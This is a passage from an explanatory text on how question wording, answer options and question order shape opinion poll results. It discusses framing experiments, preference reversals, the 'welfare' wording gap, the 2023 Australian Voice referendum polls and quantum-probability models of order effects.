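The sure option is the same in both rows, and so is the gamble, which saves 200 people on average. Either preference is reasonable, but it should not depend on whether the researcher describes the outcomes as lives saved or as deaths. Here, changing the description shifted the share choosing each option by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

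They explained it by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each additional life matters a little less than the one before. Suppose saving x lives has a value of √x. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth 24.5/3, or 8.2, so people take the sure option. If deaths are scored the same way, as negative values, 400 certain deaths count as −20 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths as −16.3, so people gamble. The square root is only an example, and any curve that flattens in both directions gives the same pattern.

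The effect is real but smaller than the first experiment suggested. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) gave the problem to 6,271 people in 36 samples from several countries. They found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 in the original. If a sample divides about evenly overall, 0.60 corresponds to a gap of just under 30 percentage points. The effect was statistically significant in 86% of the samples and about as large in the United States as elsewhere.

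The framing effect does not always appear. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, adapted the problem to COVID-19 and put it to 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020. The gap was about five points, small enough to be chance. One possible reason is that people think harder about a danger they are living through, but this does not fit well with the gap of about 20 points among respondents who knew someone who had died of the disease, though there were only 134 of them. Gaines also compared his result with 11 other estimates from 2020. None was as large as the original, but most were at least as large as the one Klein and colleagues had found. His wording may partly explain his small gap, because he repeated the figure of 600 beside the number saved, which made it easier to see that the two options had the same expected result.

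The psychologist David Mandel has questioned whether the two versions are equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, so a reader may take it to mean at least 200. On that reading, the sure option is better in the version about lives saved. In Mandel's experiments, the framing effect disappeared when he specified exactly 200. So some people who seem inconsistent may be reading the sentence as they would in ordinary conversation.

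#### Forbid and allow

In polling, the classic pair of equivalent wordings is "forbid" and "allow". Donald Rugg published the first experiment on them in 1941. He asked half of his respondents whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. Klein and colleagues report that 62% would not allow the speeches and 46% would forbid them. *Forbid Or Allow?*, by Kathy Frankovic, then the director of surveys at CBS News, gives 75% and 54% because it leaves out people with no opinion.

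Later experiments gave mixed results. Frankovic reports that in the 1989 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 32% said the law should not allow marriages between black and white people, while 19% said it should forbid them. In the same year, 35% would not allow a speech by an admitted communist and 34% would forbid it, so the choice of verb made almost no difference.

Hans Hippler and Norbert Schwarz, in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, traced the gap to people who are indifferent. To them, forbidding the speech sounds harsh and allowing it sounds like approval, so they say no to either question. Four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported this explanation. When the "no opinion" answers are excluded from Rugg's results, 25% would allow the speeches and 54% would forbid them, so the remaining 21% would apparently have said no to both questions.

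The Dutch researcher Bregje Holleman tested this explanation in ten experiments and concluded in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006) that the harshness of the verbs accounts for only part of the gap. "Allow" is also vaguer than "forbid", since it can mean either removing a barrier or not putting one up. Her earlier work, *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, indicated that the two kinds of question measure the same attitude, which people then translate differently into a yes or a no. In the earlier notation, a person's view μ can stay the same while the verb changes ε, the gap between that view and what the question measures. The forbid–allow experiments are therefore good evidence that polls can misstate how many people are on each side, but weaker evidence that people have no view until someone asks.

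#### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Experiments with bets make a stronger case. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 male students pairs of bets such as this one:

- **Safe bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- **Long shot:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

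The average payoffs are almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose the bet in each pair that they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They chose the safe bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they then asked a higher price for the long shot. When they had chosen the long shot, they asked a higher price for the safe bet only 6% of the time.

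Lichtenstein and Slovic thought people go about the two tasks differently. To set a price, they start from the amount of money they could win and adjust it downwards, usually not far enough. A choice has no such starting point, so the chance of winning counts for more. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic describes a later test of this idea. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of money, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

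Students who reversed had rated their preferences just as strong as the other students had, so indifference does not explain the reversals. A lack of incentive does not explain them either. In another of the 1971 experiments, 14 students made each choice and set each price three times, then played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel. They still reversed in 56% of the cases in which they had chosen the safe bet. At a Las Vegas casino, 87% of the gamblers who chose the safe bet in one pair put a higher price on the long shot.

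Lichtenstein and Slovic also published part of an interview with a student who had chosen the safe bet over the long shot all three times. He had priced the safe bet at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. When Lichtenstein asked if he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said he was. If he would also buy at his own prices, a trader could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safe bet he preferred, buy that back for 400, and repeat the process, making 150 points each time.

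The finding alarmed economists, because their theories assume that people rank their options consistently. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit it. They listed 13 possible flaws and designed experiments to rule them out, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers eliminated the reversals in the 1990s, in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent.

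#### Why this is evidence for preference construction

Unstable answers in a panel study have several possible causes, including a real change of mind and a vague question. These experiments rule out most of them. The bets had exact odds and payoffs, the students did both tasks in one session, and the inconsistencies ran mostly in one direction, unlike random mistakes. If the students had already ranked the bets in their heads, they could have used that ranking for both tasks. The simplest explanation is that they formed a ranking during each task, and that the task affected it. Slovic illustrates this idea with an old joke in which a baseball umpire says that pitches "ain't nothing till I call them".

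Preferences formed in this way may not last. In experiments by Simon and colleagues (2008), people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision but returned to their starting point within a week, and in one experiment within 15 minutes. This fits the lack of steady drift in Converse's panel.

People whose answers change with the wording may still have firm preferences. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions to make together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the reverse combination, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is better whatever happens. When the researchers showed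 another 86 people the combined options, all of them chose the better one. Everyone preferred more money to less, but most people could not see how that preference applied until someone added up the options for them.

Bets and imaginary epidemics are also unfamiliar, so people have little to rely on except the description. The experiments are therefore a better guide to poll questions about little-known bills than to questions about abortion.

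### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

Most wording changes in real polls alter the question's meaning. The most thoroughly tested change is in the General Social Survey, which NORC has run since 1972. Interviewers list national problems and ask whether the country is spending "too much, too little, or about the right amount" on each. Since 1984, a random half of respondents have heard "welfare" in that list and the other half "assistance to the poor".

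Rasinski reports in *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending* that 19.8% of respondents in 1985 said the country was spending too little on welfare, while 65.2% said it was spending too little on assistance to the poor. In 1986, the figures were 23.1% and 62.8%. A newspaper could have used the same survey to report either that Americans opposed spending more or that a large majority supported it.

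The gap has barely changed since. Smith (2006), in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*, combined 15 surveys with about 29,300 respondents. The gap averaged 43.7 points and ranged from 38.3 to 46.8, with no significant trend. Donald Green and Holger Kern still found a large effect when they analysed surveys up to 2010.

Few other wording changes have nearly as large an effect. The survey tests alternative names for 11 areas of spending, and for five of them (space, the environment, health, defence and foreign aid) the average difference was 1.3 points or less. But "solving the problems of the big cities" drew 26 points more support than "assistance to big cities", and "halting the rising crime rate" drew 10 points more than "law enforcement". The "halting" wording also implied that crime was rising. Its advantage shrank after 1994, when crime was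 falling, perhaps because more respondents realised this was wrong.

#### Are these two different questions?

The two phrases may get different answers because they name different things. In American usage, "welfare" mostly means cash payments to people who are not working, whereas "assistance to the poor" could also cover health care, job training or school meals. A person might want less of one and more of the other. If so, the 44-point gap measures a real difference in how people view two policies, and neither figure is biased.

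In *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, Smith cites a 1968 Gallup poll in which 32% favoured welfare payments of up to $3,200 to a family of four, while 77% wanted the government to guarantee enough work for a wage earner to make the same amount. Those are clearly different programmes, but Americans also feel differently about the people involved. On a scale from 0 to 100 degrees of warmth, they rated "poor people" about 20 degrees higher than "people on welfare".

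Rasinski argued that even small changes of wording alter what a question means to people. The older view was that wording persuades people who have no firm opinion, so it should affect the less educated most. In 1986 the gap between wordings was larger among people who had only finished high school (46.5 points) than among those who had attended college (34 points, 23.5% against 57.3%). But ignorance can't easily explain a 34-point gap among the most educated group.

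The history of the programmes fits the reply less well. In 1996 Congress replaced the main cash programme for poor families with one that had work requirements and time limits. If people had been reacting to the old programme's rules, the gap should have narrowed as the new rules took effect. Instead, it grew from 39.6 points in 1996 to 44 in 1998 and 45.2 in 2004. Many respondents seem to have been reacting to the word's reputation, which lasted longer than the programme that gave rise to it.

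Smith looked for the source of that reputation. Some researchers had suggested that "welfare" was a code word for race. Smith found that racial attitudes were correlated with support for welfare spending, but no more strongly than with support for assistance to the poor. The clearest difference was that people who thought their own taxes were too high were usually less willing to spend more on welfare, but no less willing to spend more on the poor. The word "welfare" therefore probably makes people think of waste. The political scientist Martin Gilens later gave race a larger role. He found that white Americans who believed black people were lazy were much more likely to oppose welfare, and that belief could underlie the worry about waste.

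Both explanations probably apply to the same people. Someone who hears "welfare" and thinks of fraud is answering a different question from one about the poor, and is also relying on a consideration that the word brought to mind. Unlike the disease problem, the gap does not show that anyone is inconsistent, but it does mean that neither number can be treated as the level of public support for fighting poverty. Smith warned that a politician who saw only the "welfare" figure might think it safe to cut programmes, while one who saw only the other might think they had strong backing.

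Words can also bring a value to mind without changing the policy. Schuman and Presser found in the 1970s that more Americans would allow a speech against religion when the question mentioned "freedom". Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries. The word still raised approval in the United States, and also in four of the ten other countries. The researchers attribute the difference to cultural values, arguing that a reminder of freedom only changes the answers of people who already care about it.

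### The answers on offer

Pollsters can also change a result by changing the list of possible answers, even if the question stays the same. Schuman and Presser found that adding a middle option, such as keeping things as they are, typically raised the share who chose it by 10 to 20 points. The extra people came from both sides, so the balance between the sides usually stayed about the same. Suppose 55% favour a policy and 45% oppose it when given two choices. If a fifth of each side moves to a new middle option, the result is 44% in favour, 36% against and 20% in the middle, so the policy loses its majority even though the ratio of support to opposition is unchanged.

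The spending questions have a middle option, "about the right amount", so the 80% who did not say the country was spending too little on welfare did not all favour cuts. A middle option may be the most accurate answer available to people who see reasons on both sides. It is also an easy answer for people who do not want to think about the question.

Offering an explicit "don't know" has the largest effect on obscure subjects. When Schuman and Presser's interviewers offered it, the share who gave an opinion on the two little-known bills fell from over a quarter to around 10%. On familiar subjects, far fewer people choose it. Kamoen, Van de Pol and colleagues (2018), in *I Don't Know. The Effect of Question Polarity on No-opinion Answers*, studied 31,112 users of a website that helped voters in Utrecht choose a party. Every statement had a "no opinion" button, but people used it only about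 5% of the time. Changing a statement from positive to negative, such as from allowing old cars in the city centre to banning them, changed that figure by less than one percentage point. The users were unusually educated and interested, so the figure would probably be higher in a general sample.

When pollsters offer a "don't know" option, they remove some invented opinions (nonattitudes) on obscure matters but also lose some real opinions on familiar ones. Jon Krosnick and colleagues tested the option in nine experiments and found that it mostly attracted people with less education and people who were tired or making little effort. Answers were no less consistent over time when the option was left out. If it had removed only nonattitudes, answers should have been more consistent when it was offered.

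### When people hear both sides

A split-ballot experiment gives each person one wording and no time to discuss it. In politics, people usually hear from opposing sides. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault argued in 2004 that, by leaving out opposing arguments, framing experiments had exaggerated how easily people are led.

One survey experiment asked people whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally. When interviewers first mentioned the importance of free speech, 85% were in favour, compared with 45% when they mentioned the risk of violence instead. Among respondents who heard both arguments, answers depended more on personal values. Those who cared most about order tended to oppose the rally, and those who cared most about freedom tended to support it. Similarly, in an experiment on government spending for the poor, hearing both sides made liberals and conservatives more likely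 to take the position that matched their ideology.

James Druckman found in 2004 that the effect of equivalent wordings also shrank, and often vanished, when people read the opposite description as well or discussed the problem with others who had read it.

But hearing two sides does not always restore balance. In 2007 Dennis Chong and Druckman published experiments on opinions about a proposal to limit urban growth and a hate-group rally. They had first asked other people to rate how strong possible arguments seemed. Two strong opposing arguments roughly cancelled out. A strong argument beat a weak one, even when people heard the weak one more than once, and a weak argument sometimes drove people towards the other side. Competition therefore protects people from poor arguments more than from debates in which only one side has a good argument.

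In a later study, Chong and Druckman found that timing also matters. When they presented the opposing arguments days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the one they had heard last, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had formed an overall judgment when they heard the first argument were more likely to keep that judgment.

*Real, but Limited*, a meta-analysis by Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner, combined 138 experiments on political framing. Frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but hardly any on behaviour. The effects on attitudes were much smaller when people encountered competing frames. Most of the experiments measured opinions within minutes of a single message, so the average effect on attitudes is likely to be larger than a campaign could achieve with one message. Polls resemble these experiments more than elections do, because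 a respondent hears one version of a question, answers at once and does not have to act on the answer.

### The Voice referendum in Australia

On 14 October 2023, Australians voted on whether to recognise Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in the constitution by creating a Voice, a body that would advise parliament and the government on matters affecting Indigenous Australians. To pass, the proposal needed a majority of all votes and a majority in at least four of the six states. It got 39.9% of the vote and lost in every state. Early in the year, it had looked likely to win. The table gives percentages from Newspoll, a regular poll for *The Australian* newspaper.

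| Newspoll survey, 2023 | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | 56 | 37 | 7 |
| Early April | 53 | 39 | 8 |
| Early June | 46 | 43 | 11 |
| Mid-July | 41 | 48 | 11 |
| Early September | 38 | 53 | 9 |
| October (final) | 37 | 57 | 6 |

A change of wording may account for a little of the fall. Newspoll first used the exact question from the ballot paper in its June survey, and support was seven points lower than in April. But support kept falling afterwards with the wording unchanged, and other pollsters recorded a similar decline. The final polls also had No well ahead, so most of the change was real.

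Response options made the early Yes lead look more solid than it was. Around the start of 2023, the pollster Resolve found 47% in favour, 30% against and 23% undecided. When it offered only yes and no, the result was 60% to 40%. Yes was well ahead in both results but had a majority only in the second. Many people had heard little about the Voice at that point, and a body that would let Indigenous people advise on their own affairs sounds reasonable to someone who has not yet heard an objection. If this explanation is right, many early supporters formed their preference while answering, and the campaign gave them more to consider.

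The most common alternative explanation for the decline in support is party leadership. The Nationals, the smaller party in the conservative opposition, came out against the Voice in November 2022, and the larger Liberal Party followed in April 2023. Australians had voted on 44 constitutional proposals before and passed only eight, all with support from both major parties. Support for the Voice fell fastest after the Liberals' decision, which is consistent with this explanation. But it had already slipped before April, and it kept falling for months instead of dropping once and levelling off. It also fell among voters for the governing Labor Party, whose leaders were campaigning for Yes. Party loyalty can explain why conservative voters turned against the proposal, but not why Labor voters did.

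The No campaign's arguments could have supplied one. Its main claims were that the Voice would divide Australians by race and that nobody knew how it would work. One of its slogans, "If you don't know, vote No", gave undecided people a reason to choose a side without learning more. The Yes campaign raised far more money, so No did not win by being heard more often. That is consistent with Chong and Druckman's finding that an argument's strength matters more than repetition, though nobody randomly assigned Australians to hear one campaign or the other.

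Some commentators blamed the cost of living, which may have made constitutional reform seem like a distraction. The timing fits poorly, because inflation peaked at the end of 2022, while Yes was still ahead, and fell through most of the campaign. But mortgage payments were still rising, so the cost of living may have played some part. False claims about the Voice also circulated widely, but it is hard to tell how many votes they changed, since people who already opposed it were more likely to believe them.

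The best evidence on motives comes from a survey of more than 4,000 people that Nicholas Biddle and colleagues at the Australian National University ran after the vote. No voters most often gave the fear of division as a reason, but people who explain their vote afterwards may be repeating what they heard in the campaign, so this doesn't show that the argument about division caused the fall in support. The survey also found that 87% of all voters, and 76% of No voters, thought it was important for Indigenous people to have a say in matters that affect them. This result is harder to dismiss, because No voters had little reason to agree with a statement so close to the case for Yes. As with "assistance to the poor" and "welfare", many people supported a broad aim but rejected a particular way of pursuing it. The early polls may have accurately measured how many Australians liked the idea of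 a Voice, but most of those people had not yet heard the case against putting one in the constitution.

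## How much does the order of the questions matter?

In 1948, interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should let in communist reporters to send news back to their own countries. When this question came first, 37% said yes. When it followed a question about whether a communist country such as Russia should let in American reporters, 73% said yes. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published the experiment in 1950. Researchers call this kind of difference an order effect, because only the order of the questions had changed. The 36-point gap is nearly as large as the one between the wordings "welfare" and "assistance to the poor".

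### Treating both sides alike

The usual explanation is the norm of even-handedness, the idea that both sides should have the same rights. Most Americans wanted Russia to admit American reporters, and after saying so, many apparently felt they could not refuse communist reporters the same access. People who were asked about communist reporters first had no such comparison in mind.

If fairness is the reason, the effect should depend on how people answered the first question. Smith, in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, found that it did in a later version of the experiment. Among people who would keep communist reporters out, 40% thought a communist country should admit American reporters when that question came first, but only 22% thought so when they had already refused the communist reporters. Nearly everyone who would let communist reporters in also thought American reporters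 should be admitted, whichever question came first. The comparison is imperfect, because the order also affected how many people refused the communist reporters.

Question order had a similar effect on support for compulsory national service. *Conditional Order Effects* (Smith, 1982) reports that 43.4% of respondents strongly favoured a year of service for young men when that question came first, and 33.1% when it followed the same question about young women. Most or all of the drop was among people who opposed service for women.

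Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, tested order effects on 25,640 people in 12 countries. To test the effect of even-handedness, they used two questions from a 1947 Gallup poll about whether labour unions and businesses should be allowed to spend money to help elect or defeat candidates. In 1947, support for union spending was 23% when that question came first and 16% when it came second. Support for business spending was 13% when that question came first and 24% when it came second.

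Stark and colleagues reasoned that the norm could only change answers where people already favoured one side. In the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Britain, people were more willing to let unions spend money than businesses, and support for business spending rose by four to six points when the question about unions came first. People in Denmark and Taiwan favoured businesses, and support for union spending rose by about five points when the question about unions came second. In Germany, Norway and Sweden, people treated the two about equally, and the order made no significant difference. Iceland was an exception, because people there favoured businesses, and being asked about unions first raised their support for business spending further.

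These results support the explanation, but Stark and colleagues used the same answers to judge which side people favoured and to measure the order effect. If the people who heard about unions first happened to be more relaxed about money in politics, the data would show both a preference for unions and a rise in support for businesses. This is unlikely to have happened by chance in six countries, but chance could have made the match look closer than it is.

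Stark and colleagues did not find evidence that more educated people are less sensitive to question order. Only two of their 44 tests for a difference by education were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. Earlier research had found some evidence of lower sensitivity, which might arise because more educated people think of fairness without a prompt.

Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment on reporters as well as the disease experiment, replacing the communist countries with North Korea or another country. The effect was statistically significant in only 13 of their 36 samples, but 28 of the 36 had fewer than 150 people. The effect was clear when they combined all the samples.

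### A specific question before a general one

In the experiments on fairness, the answer to the second question usually moves towards the answer to the first. It moved away from the first answer when Schuman and Presser tested a pair of questions about abortion in 1979. The general question was whether a married woman who does not want any more children should be able to get a legal abortion. The specific one was about a pregnancy with a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. Support on the general question was 12.6 points lower when the specific one came first. Support on the specific question was about the same in either order.

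Stark and colleagues repeated the experiment in all 12 countries. The table gives the percentage in favour of legal abortion in some of their samples, with the 1979 result for comparison.

| Sample | No more children, asked first | No more children, asked second | Serious defect, asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1979 | 60.7 | 48.1 | 84.0 |
| United States, 2014 (Gallup) | 65.0 | 54.8 | 72.9 |
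| Germany (GESIS panel) | 77.7 | 56.9 | 89.4 |
| Norway | 85.9 | 75.2 | 85.9 |
| Denmark | 91.5 | 81.6 | 91.4 |
| Japan | 41.2 | 42.9 | 67.0 |

Support on the general question fell in every country except Japan, although in one of the two American samples the drop was only marginally significant. Japan was the only country where all the interviews were face to face. The Japanese question also asked whether an abortion would be "OK" instead of whether it should be legal.

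Schuman and Presser's main explanation was subtraction. People who hear the general question first may count a possible birth defect among the woman's reasons for wanting an abortion. If they have just answered a question about birth defects, they assume the general question is about other reasons and leave that one out.

The evidence is mostly against the subtraction explanation. When Bishop and colleagues asked people to explain their answers to the general question, nobody mentioned birth defects. Smith found that the drop was about as large among people who opposed abortion even for a serious defect (12.8 points) as among those who supported it (13.1 points). The opponents had no reason to subtract that case, though there were only about 100 of them. Subtraction also takes some thought, so it should affect educated people more, but Stark and colleagues found no sign of that.

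A second explanation is contrast. Not wanting another child may seem a weaker reason just after a question about a serious defect, as a medium weight feels light to someone who has just put down a heavy one. This is hard to square with the results from Norway and Denmark, where support was equal for both reasons when each came first. Stark and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no question may be too crude to reveal a difference, since people could say yes to both reasons even if they found one much stronger. But the order effect was no larger in countries where support for the two reasons differed more. Smith suggests a third possibility, that after the specific question people take the general one to be about a woman with no special circumstances. This could lower support among people on both sides.

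### How common are order effects?

Order can also affect questions that pollsters ask regularly. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* cites a December 2008 poll in which 88% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country when they had just been asked whether they approved of President George W. Bush, compared with 78% when they had not.

Most questions are less sensitive. Smith checked 358 questions in the 1988 General Social Survey whose position varied between versions of the questionnaire. After adjusting for the sample design, he found 14 significant differences and judged that about six were real. His results and a similar check of a Detroit survey suggest that about one question in 40 to 60 has an unplanned order effect. The true rate is probably higher, because both surveys kept closely related questions together in a fixed order,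 and those are the questions most likely to affect each other. Putting unrelated questions in between usually weakens the effect, but some effects persist even when the gap is long.

A small change in the total can hide larger changes among individuals. In one experiment, interviewers asked people about their confidence in major companies either before or after six gloomy statements about society, including that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer. Among people who agreed with three of the statements, the share with a great deal of confidence fell from 33% when the confidence question came first to 10% when it came after the statements. Among people who agreed with none, it rose from 40% to 51.5%. These were small groups of 40 to 94 people, but if the pattern is real, the shifts partly cancelled out in the total.

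Comparisons between groups may hold up better than the percentages themselves. When Stark and colleagues compared countries' results under the two question orders, the correlations were between 0.91 and 0.99. A researcher using either questionnaire would have ranked the countries almost the same way, but could have been wrong by 20 points about the level of support in Germany.

### The share who give the same answer twice

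Order effects can raise or lower support for either question, but they seem to follow a rule. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, predicted that for two yes-or-no questions asked back to back, the share of people who give the same answer to both does not depend on the order. In the form that *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) uses, with A and B for the questions, the rule is

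P(yes to A, then yes to B) + P(no to A, then no to B) = P(yes to B, then yes to A) + P(no to B, then no to A)

In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether Vice President Al Gore was. Half heard the question about Clinton first. The table includes only people who answered yes or no to both questions.

| Answers | Clinton first (447 people) | Gore first (432 people) |
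|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 48.99% | 56.25% |
| No to both | 28.86% | 21.30% |
| **Same answer to both** | **77.85%** | **77.55%** |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 4.47% | 2.55% |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 17.67% | 19.91% |

The share who said yes to Clinton, whether or not they also said yes to Gore, was 53.5% when his question came first and 58.8% when it came second. Gore's share was 76.2% when his question came first and 66.7% when it came second. Gore therefore led by about 23 points when comparing the results from each man's question asked first, and by 8 points when comparing those from each asked second. The share who gave the same answer to both questions differed by only 0.3 points between the two orders, because asking about Gore first raised "yes to both" by almost exactly as much as it lowered "no to both".

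One poll is a weak test, because with samples of this size, chance could explain a difference of up to about 5.5 points between the two shares. In 2014, Wang, Busemeyer and two colleagues tested the rule on 70 national surveys. Inside Science's *Quantum Math Could Explain Irrational Reasoning* (2014) reports that 66 came from the Pew Research Center and four from Gallup. Each survey had between 651 and 3,006 respondents, according to *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2016).

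Costello and Watts reproduce the main results in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*. Across the 66 Pew surveys, order effects were clear (p = 0.0004), but departures from the rule were no larger than chance would produce (p = 0.46). The test is less demanding than the number of surveys suggests, because the rule holds automatically when the order barely changes any of the answers. Only 17 of the 72 studies, which included two laboratory experiments, had an order effect above 10 points on the researchers' measure. The rule held in those 17 too, apart from sampling error, which is stronger evidence for it.

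Under this rule, the share of people who give the same answer to both questions does not depend on which is asked first, but the rule fails in some cases. Inside Science reports that it did not hold in a survey with a third question between the two. It also failed in a 1999 Gallup poll that asked whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. The share who gave the same answer for both players was 66% in one order and 81% in the other. Before each question, interviewers explained why the player was banned. Wang and Busemeyer argue that these explanations broke a condition of the rule, that only the first answer may change how people approach the second question.

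*Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects that the explanation could count as part of each question. The two longer questions would then be back to back, and the rule should hold. This objection is somewhat convincing, because many ordinary poll questions begin with a sentence of background. The rule also failed for two of the four topics with order effects in *Perceptions of document relevance*, a study of how people judge search results, but the study's samples were very small.

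### An explanation from quantum probability

Wang and Busemeyer derived the rule from quantum probability, the mathematics that physicists use for measurements whose results depend on their order. They do not claim that quantum physics explains how the brain works. Wang told Inside Science that ordinary neural circuits could produce the same behaviour.

In the simplest version of the model, an arrow of length 1 represents a person's state of mind. Each question has two axes at right angles, one for yes and one for no. The closer the arrow is to an axis, the more likely that answer is, and its probability is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and the axis. After the person answers, the arrow moves to the axis for that answer and starts from there for the second question.

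Suppose the "yes" axes for Clinton and Gore are at an angle θ. The "no" axes are then at the same angle, so whatever someone says first, the chance of giving the same answer next is cos²θ. If p is the share who say yes to the first question, then

share giving the same answer = p × cos²θ + (1 − p) × cos²θ = cos²θ

The share of people who say yes to the first question, p, depends on which question comes first, but it doesn't affect the share who give the same answer to both. In Wang and Busemeyer's illustration, where θ is 45 degrees, 70% would trust Clinton if he came first, and 96% would trust Gore if he came first. In either order, 50% would trust whichever man came second, and 50% would give the same answer about both men.

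This version is too simple for the real poll. It implies that people who say yes to Clinton are as likely to say yes to Gore next as the other way round. In the Gallup data, 92% of those who said yes to Clinton first then said yes to Gore, while 74% of those who said yes to Gore first then said yes to Clinton. Wang and Busemeyer's full model allows more dimensions, which removes this restriction but keeps the rule. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchene and Guerci, 2016) also distinguishes the rule from the extra equations that the simplest models have to satisfy, since data can fit the rule without fitting those equations.

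Another objection is that people tend to repeat themselves. If the arrow moves when someone answers about Gore, their answer about Clinton becomes uncertain again, even if they gave it a moment ago. In the 45-degree example, they would have only a 50% chance of repeating it. In *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019) accept that the basic model cannot explain both order effects and reliably repeated answers, and propose a more general one. In *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, Busemeyer and Wang (2017) tested the prediction on 325 people and reported that answers did become less certain after a question on another issue.

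### Explanations from ordinary probability

Wang and Busemeyer showed that standard models based on ordinary probability do not generally imply the rule. Other researchers have since found some that do. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* discusses models in which some people repeat their first answer. As a simple example, suppose a share r of people do this whatever the second question is, and everyone else gives their own view on both. If a share S of the second group would give the same answer to both anyway, then

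share giving the same answer = r + (1 − r) × S

Nothing on the right depends on the order of the questions, but the totals do, because the repeaters pull the second result towards the first. If r is one-third, Clinton gets 61% and Gore 69% when their questions come second. The actual figures were 59% and 67%. The differences are well within sampling error, although this value of r was chosen to fit the actual figures.

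The simple version cannot explain every order effect. In a 1995 Gallup poll about the Republican politicians Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, Dole's lead on honesty was larger when each man was asked about second than when each was asked about first. Repetition would have made the lead smaller. Even so, the rule held to within 0.3 points.

Costello and Watts propose that people judge how likely something is by recalling examples from memory, with some random error. Examples just used for the first question are easier to recall, so they count for more in the second. Costello and Watts prove that this changes "yes to both" and "no to both" by equal and opposite amounts. But their formula raises the "yes" total for the second question whenever the two judgments tend to go together, so it does not easily explain why Gore's total fell when his question came second. The model does also account for patterns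 in people's probability estimates that the quantum model gets wrong.

The quantum model has the advantage that it predicted the rule without being adjusted to fit the data. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition*, a review from July 2026, still treats the rule as a sign of quantum-like judgment. But ordinary models can also produce the rule, so the surveys are better evidence that order effects follow a pattern than that quantum probability explains it. In most of these models, the first answer helps shape the second. Wang and Busemeyer expect this mainly when questions are new or unusual and people have to work out an answer on the spot, which is close to Zaller and Feldman's view.

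### What changing the order can fix

The order of the possible answers matters too. *Eliminating order effects in association tasks*, a paper from the polling company Ipsos, notes that many studies have found that people's choice from a list depends partly on where each answer appears. Order also affects how people rate the items in a list. Hitczenko, a survey methodologist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, studied questions about ways of paying from 2012 to 2014, and found that the further one item came below another in the list, the more likely it was to get the lower rating of the two.

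Pollsters often deal with order effects by changing the order at random, as AP-NORC did when it reversed the answers on presidential approval for half its sample. Suppose 10% of respondents always pick the first answer, and the rest favour a policy by 60% to 40%. The result is 64% in favour if "favour" comes first and 54% if "oppose" does. Using each order for half the sample gives 59%. This removes the advantage of coming first, but the careless answers still pull the result towards an even split.

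Randomising the order of questions stops a pollster from giving one politician the better position every time, and it lets researchers measure the order effect. If the order stays the same from one poll to the next, a trend may be reliable even when the level in each poll is not. Changing the order between polls can produce a shift that looks like a change of opinion.

In the 1948 experiment, combining the two equal halves of the sample would have given 55% in favour of admitting communist reporters. That figure averages the answers of people who had just thought about American reporters in Russia with the answers of people who had not. It matches neither half's result, and there is no reason to think it is what Americans "really" believed. The 37% result when the question came first is not a neutral measure either, because people hearing a first question still have the news, the interviewer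 and the survey's introduction in mind.

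## Do individual errors cancel when the answers are added?

A poll's total can be stable even when individual answers are not. If as many people mistakenly say yes as mistakenly say no, the errors cancel and the percentage is correct. Several political scientists have defended polls on these grounds, including Philip Converse, who had suggested in a 1964 paper that most people answer a typical policy question at random. In 1990 he argued that random answers largely cancel out in a big sample, so the total still reflects the views of people who know something about the subject.

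### Steady totals from unsteady people

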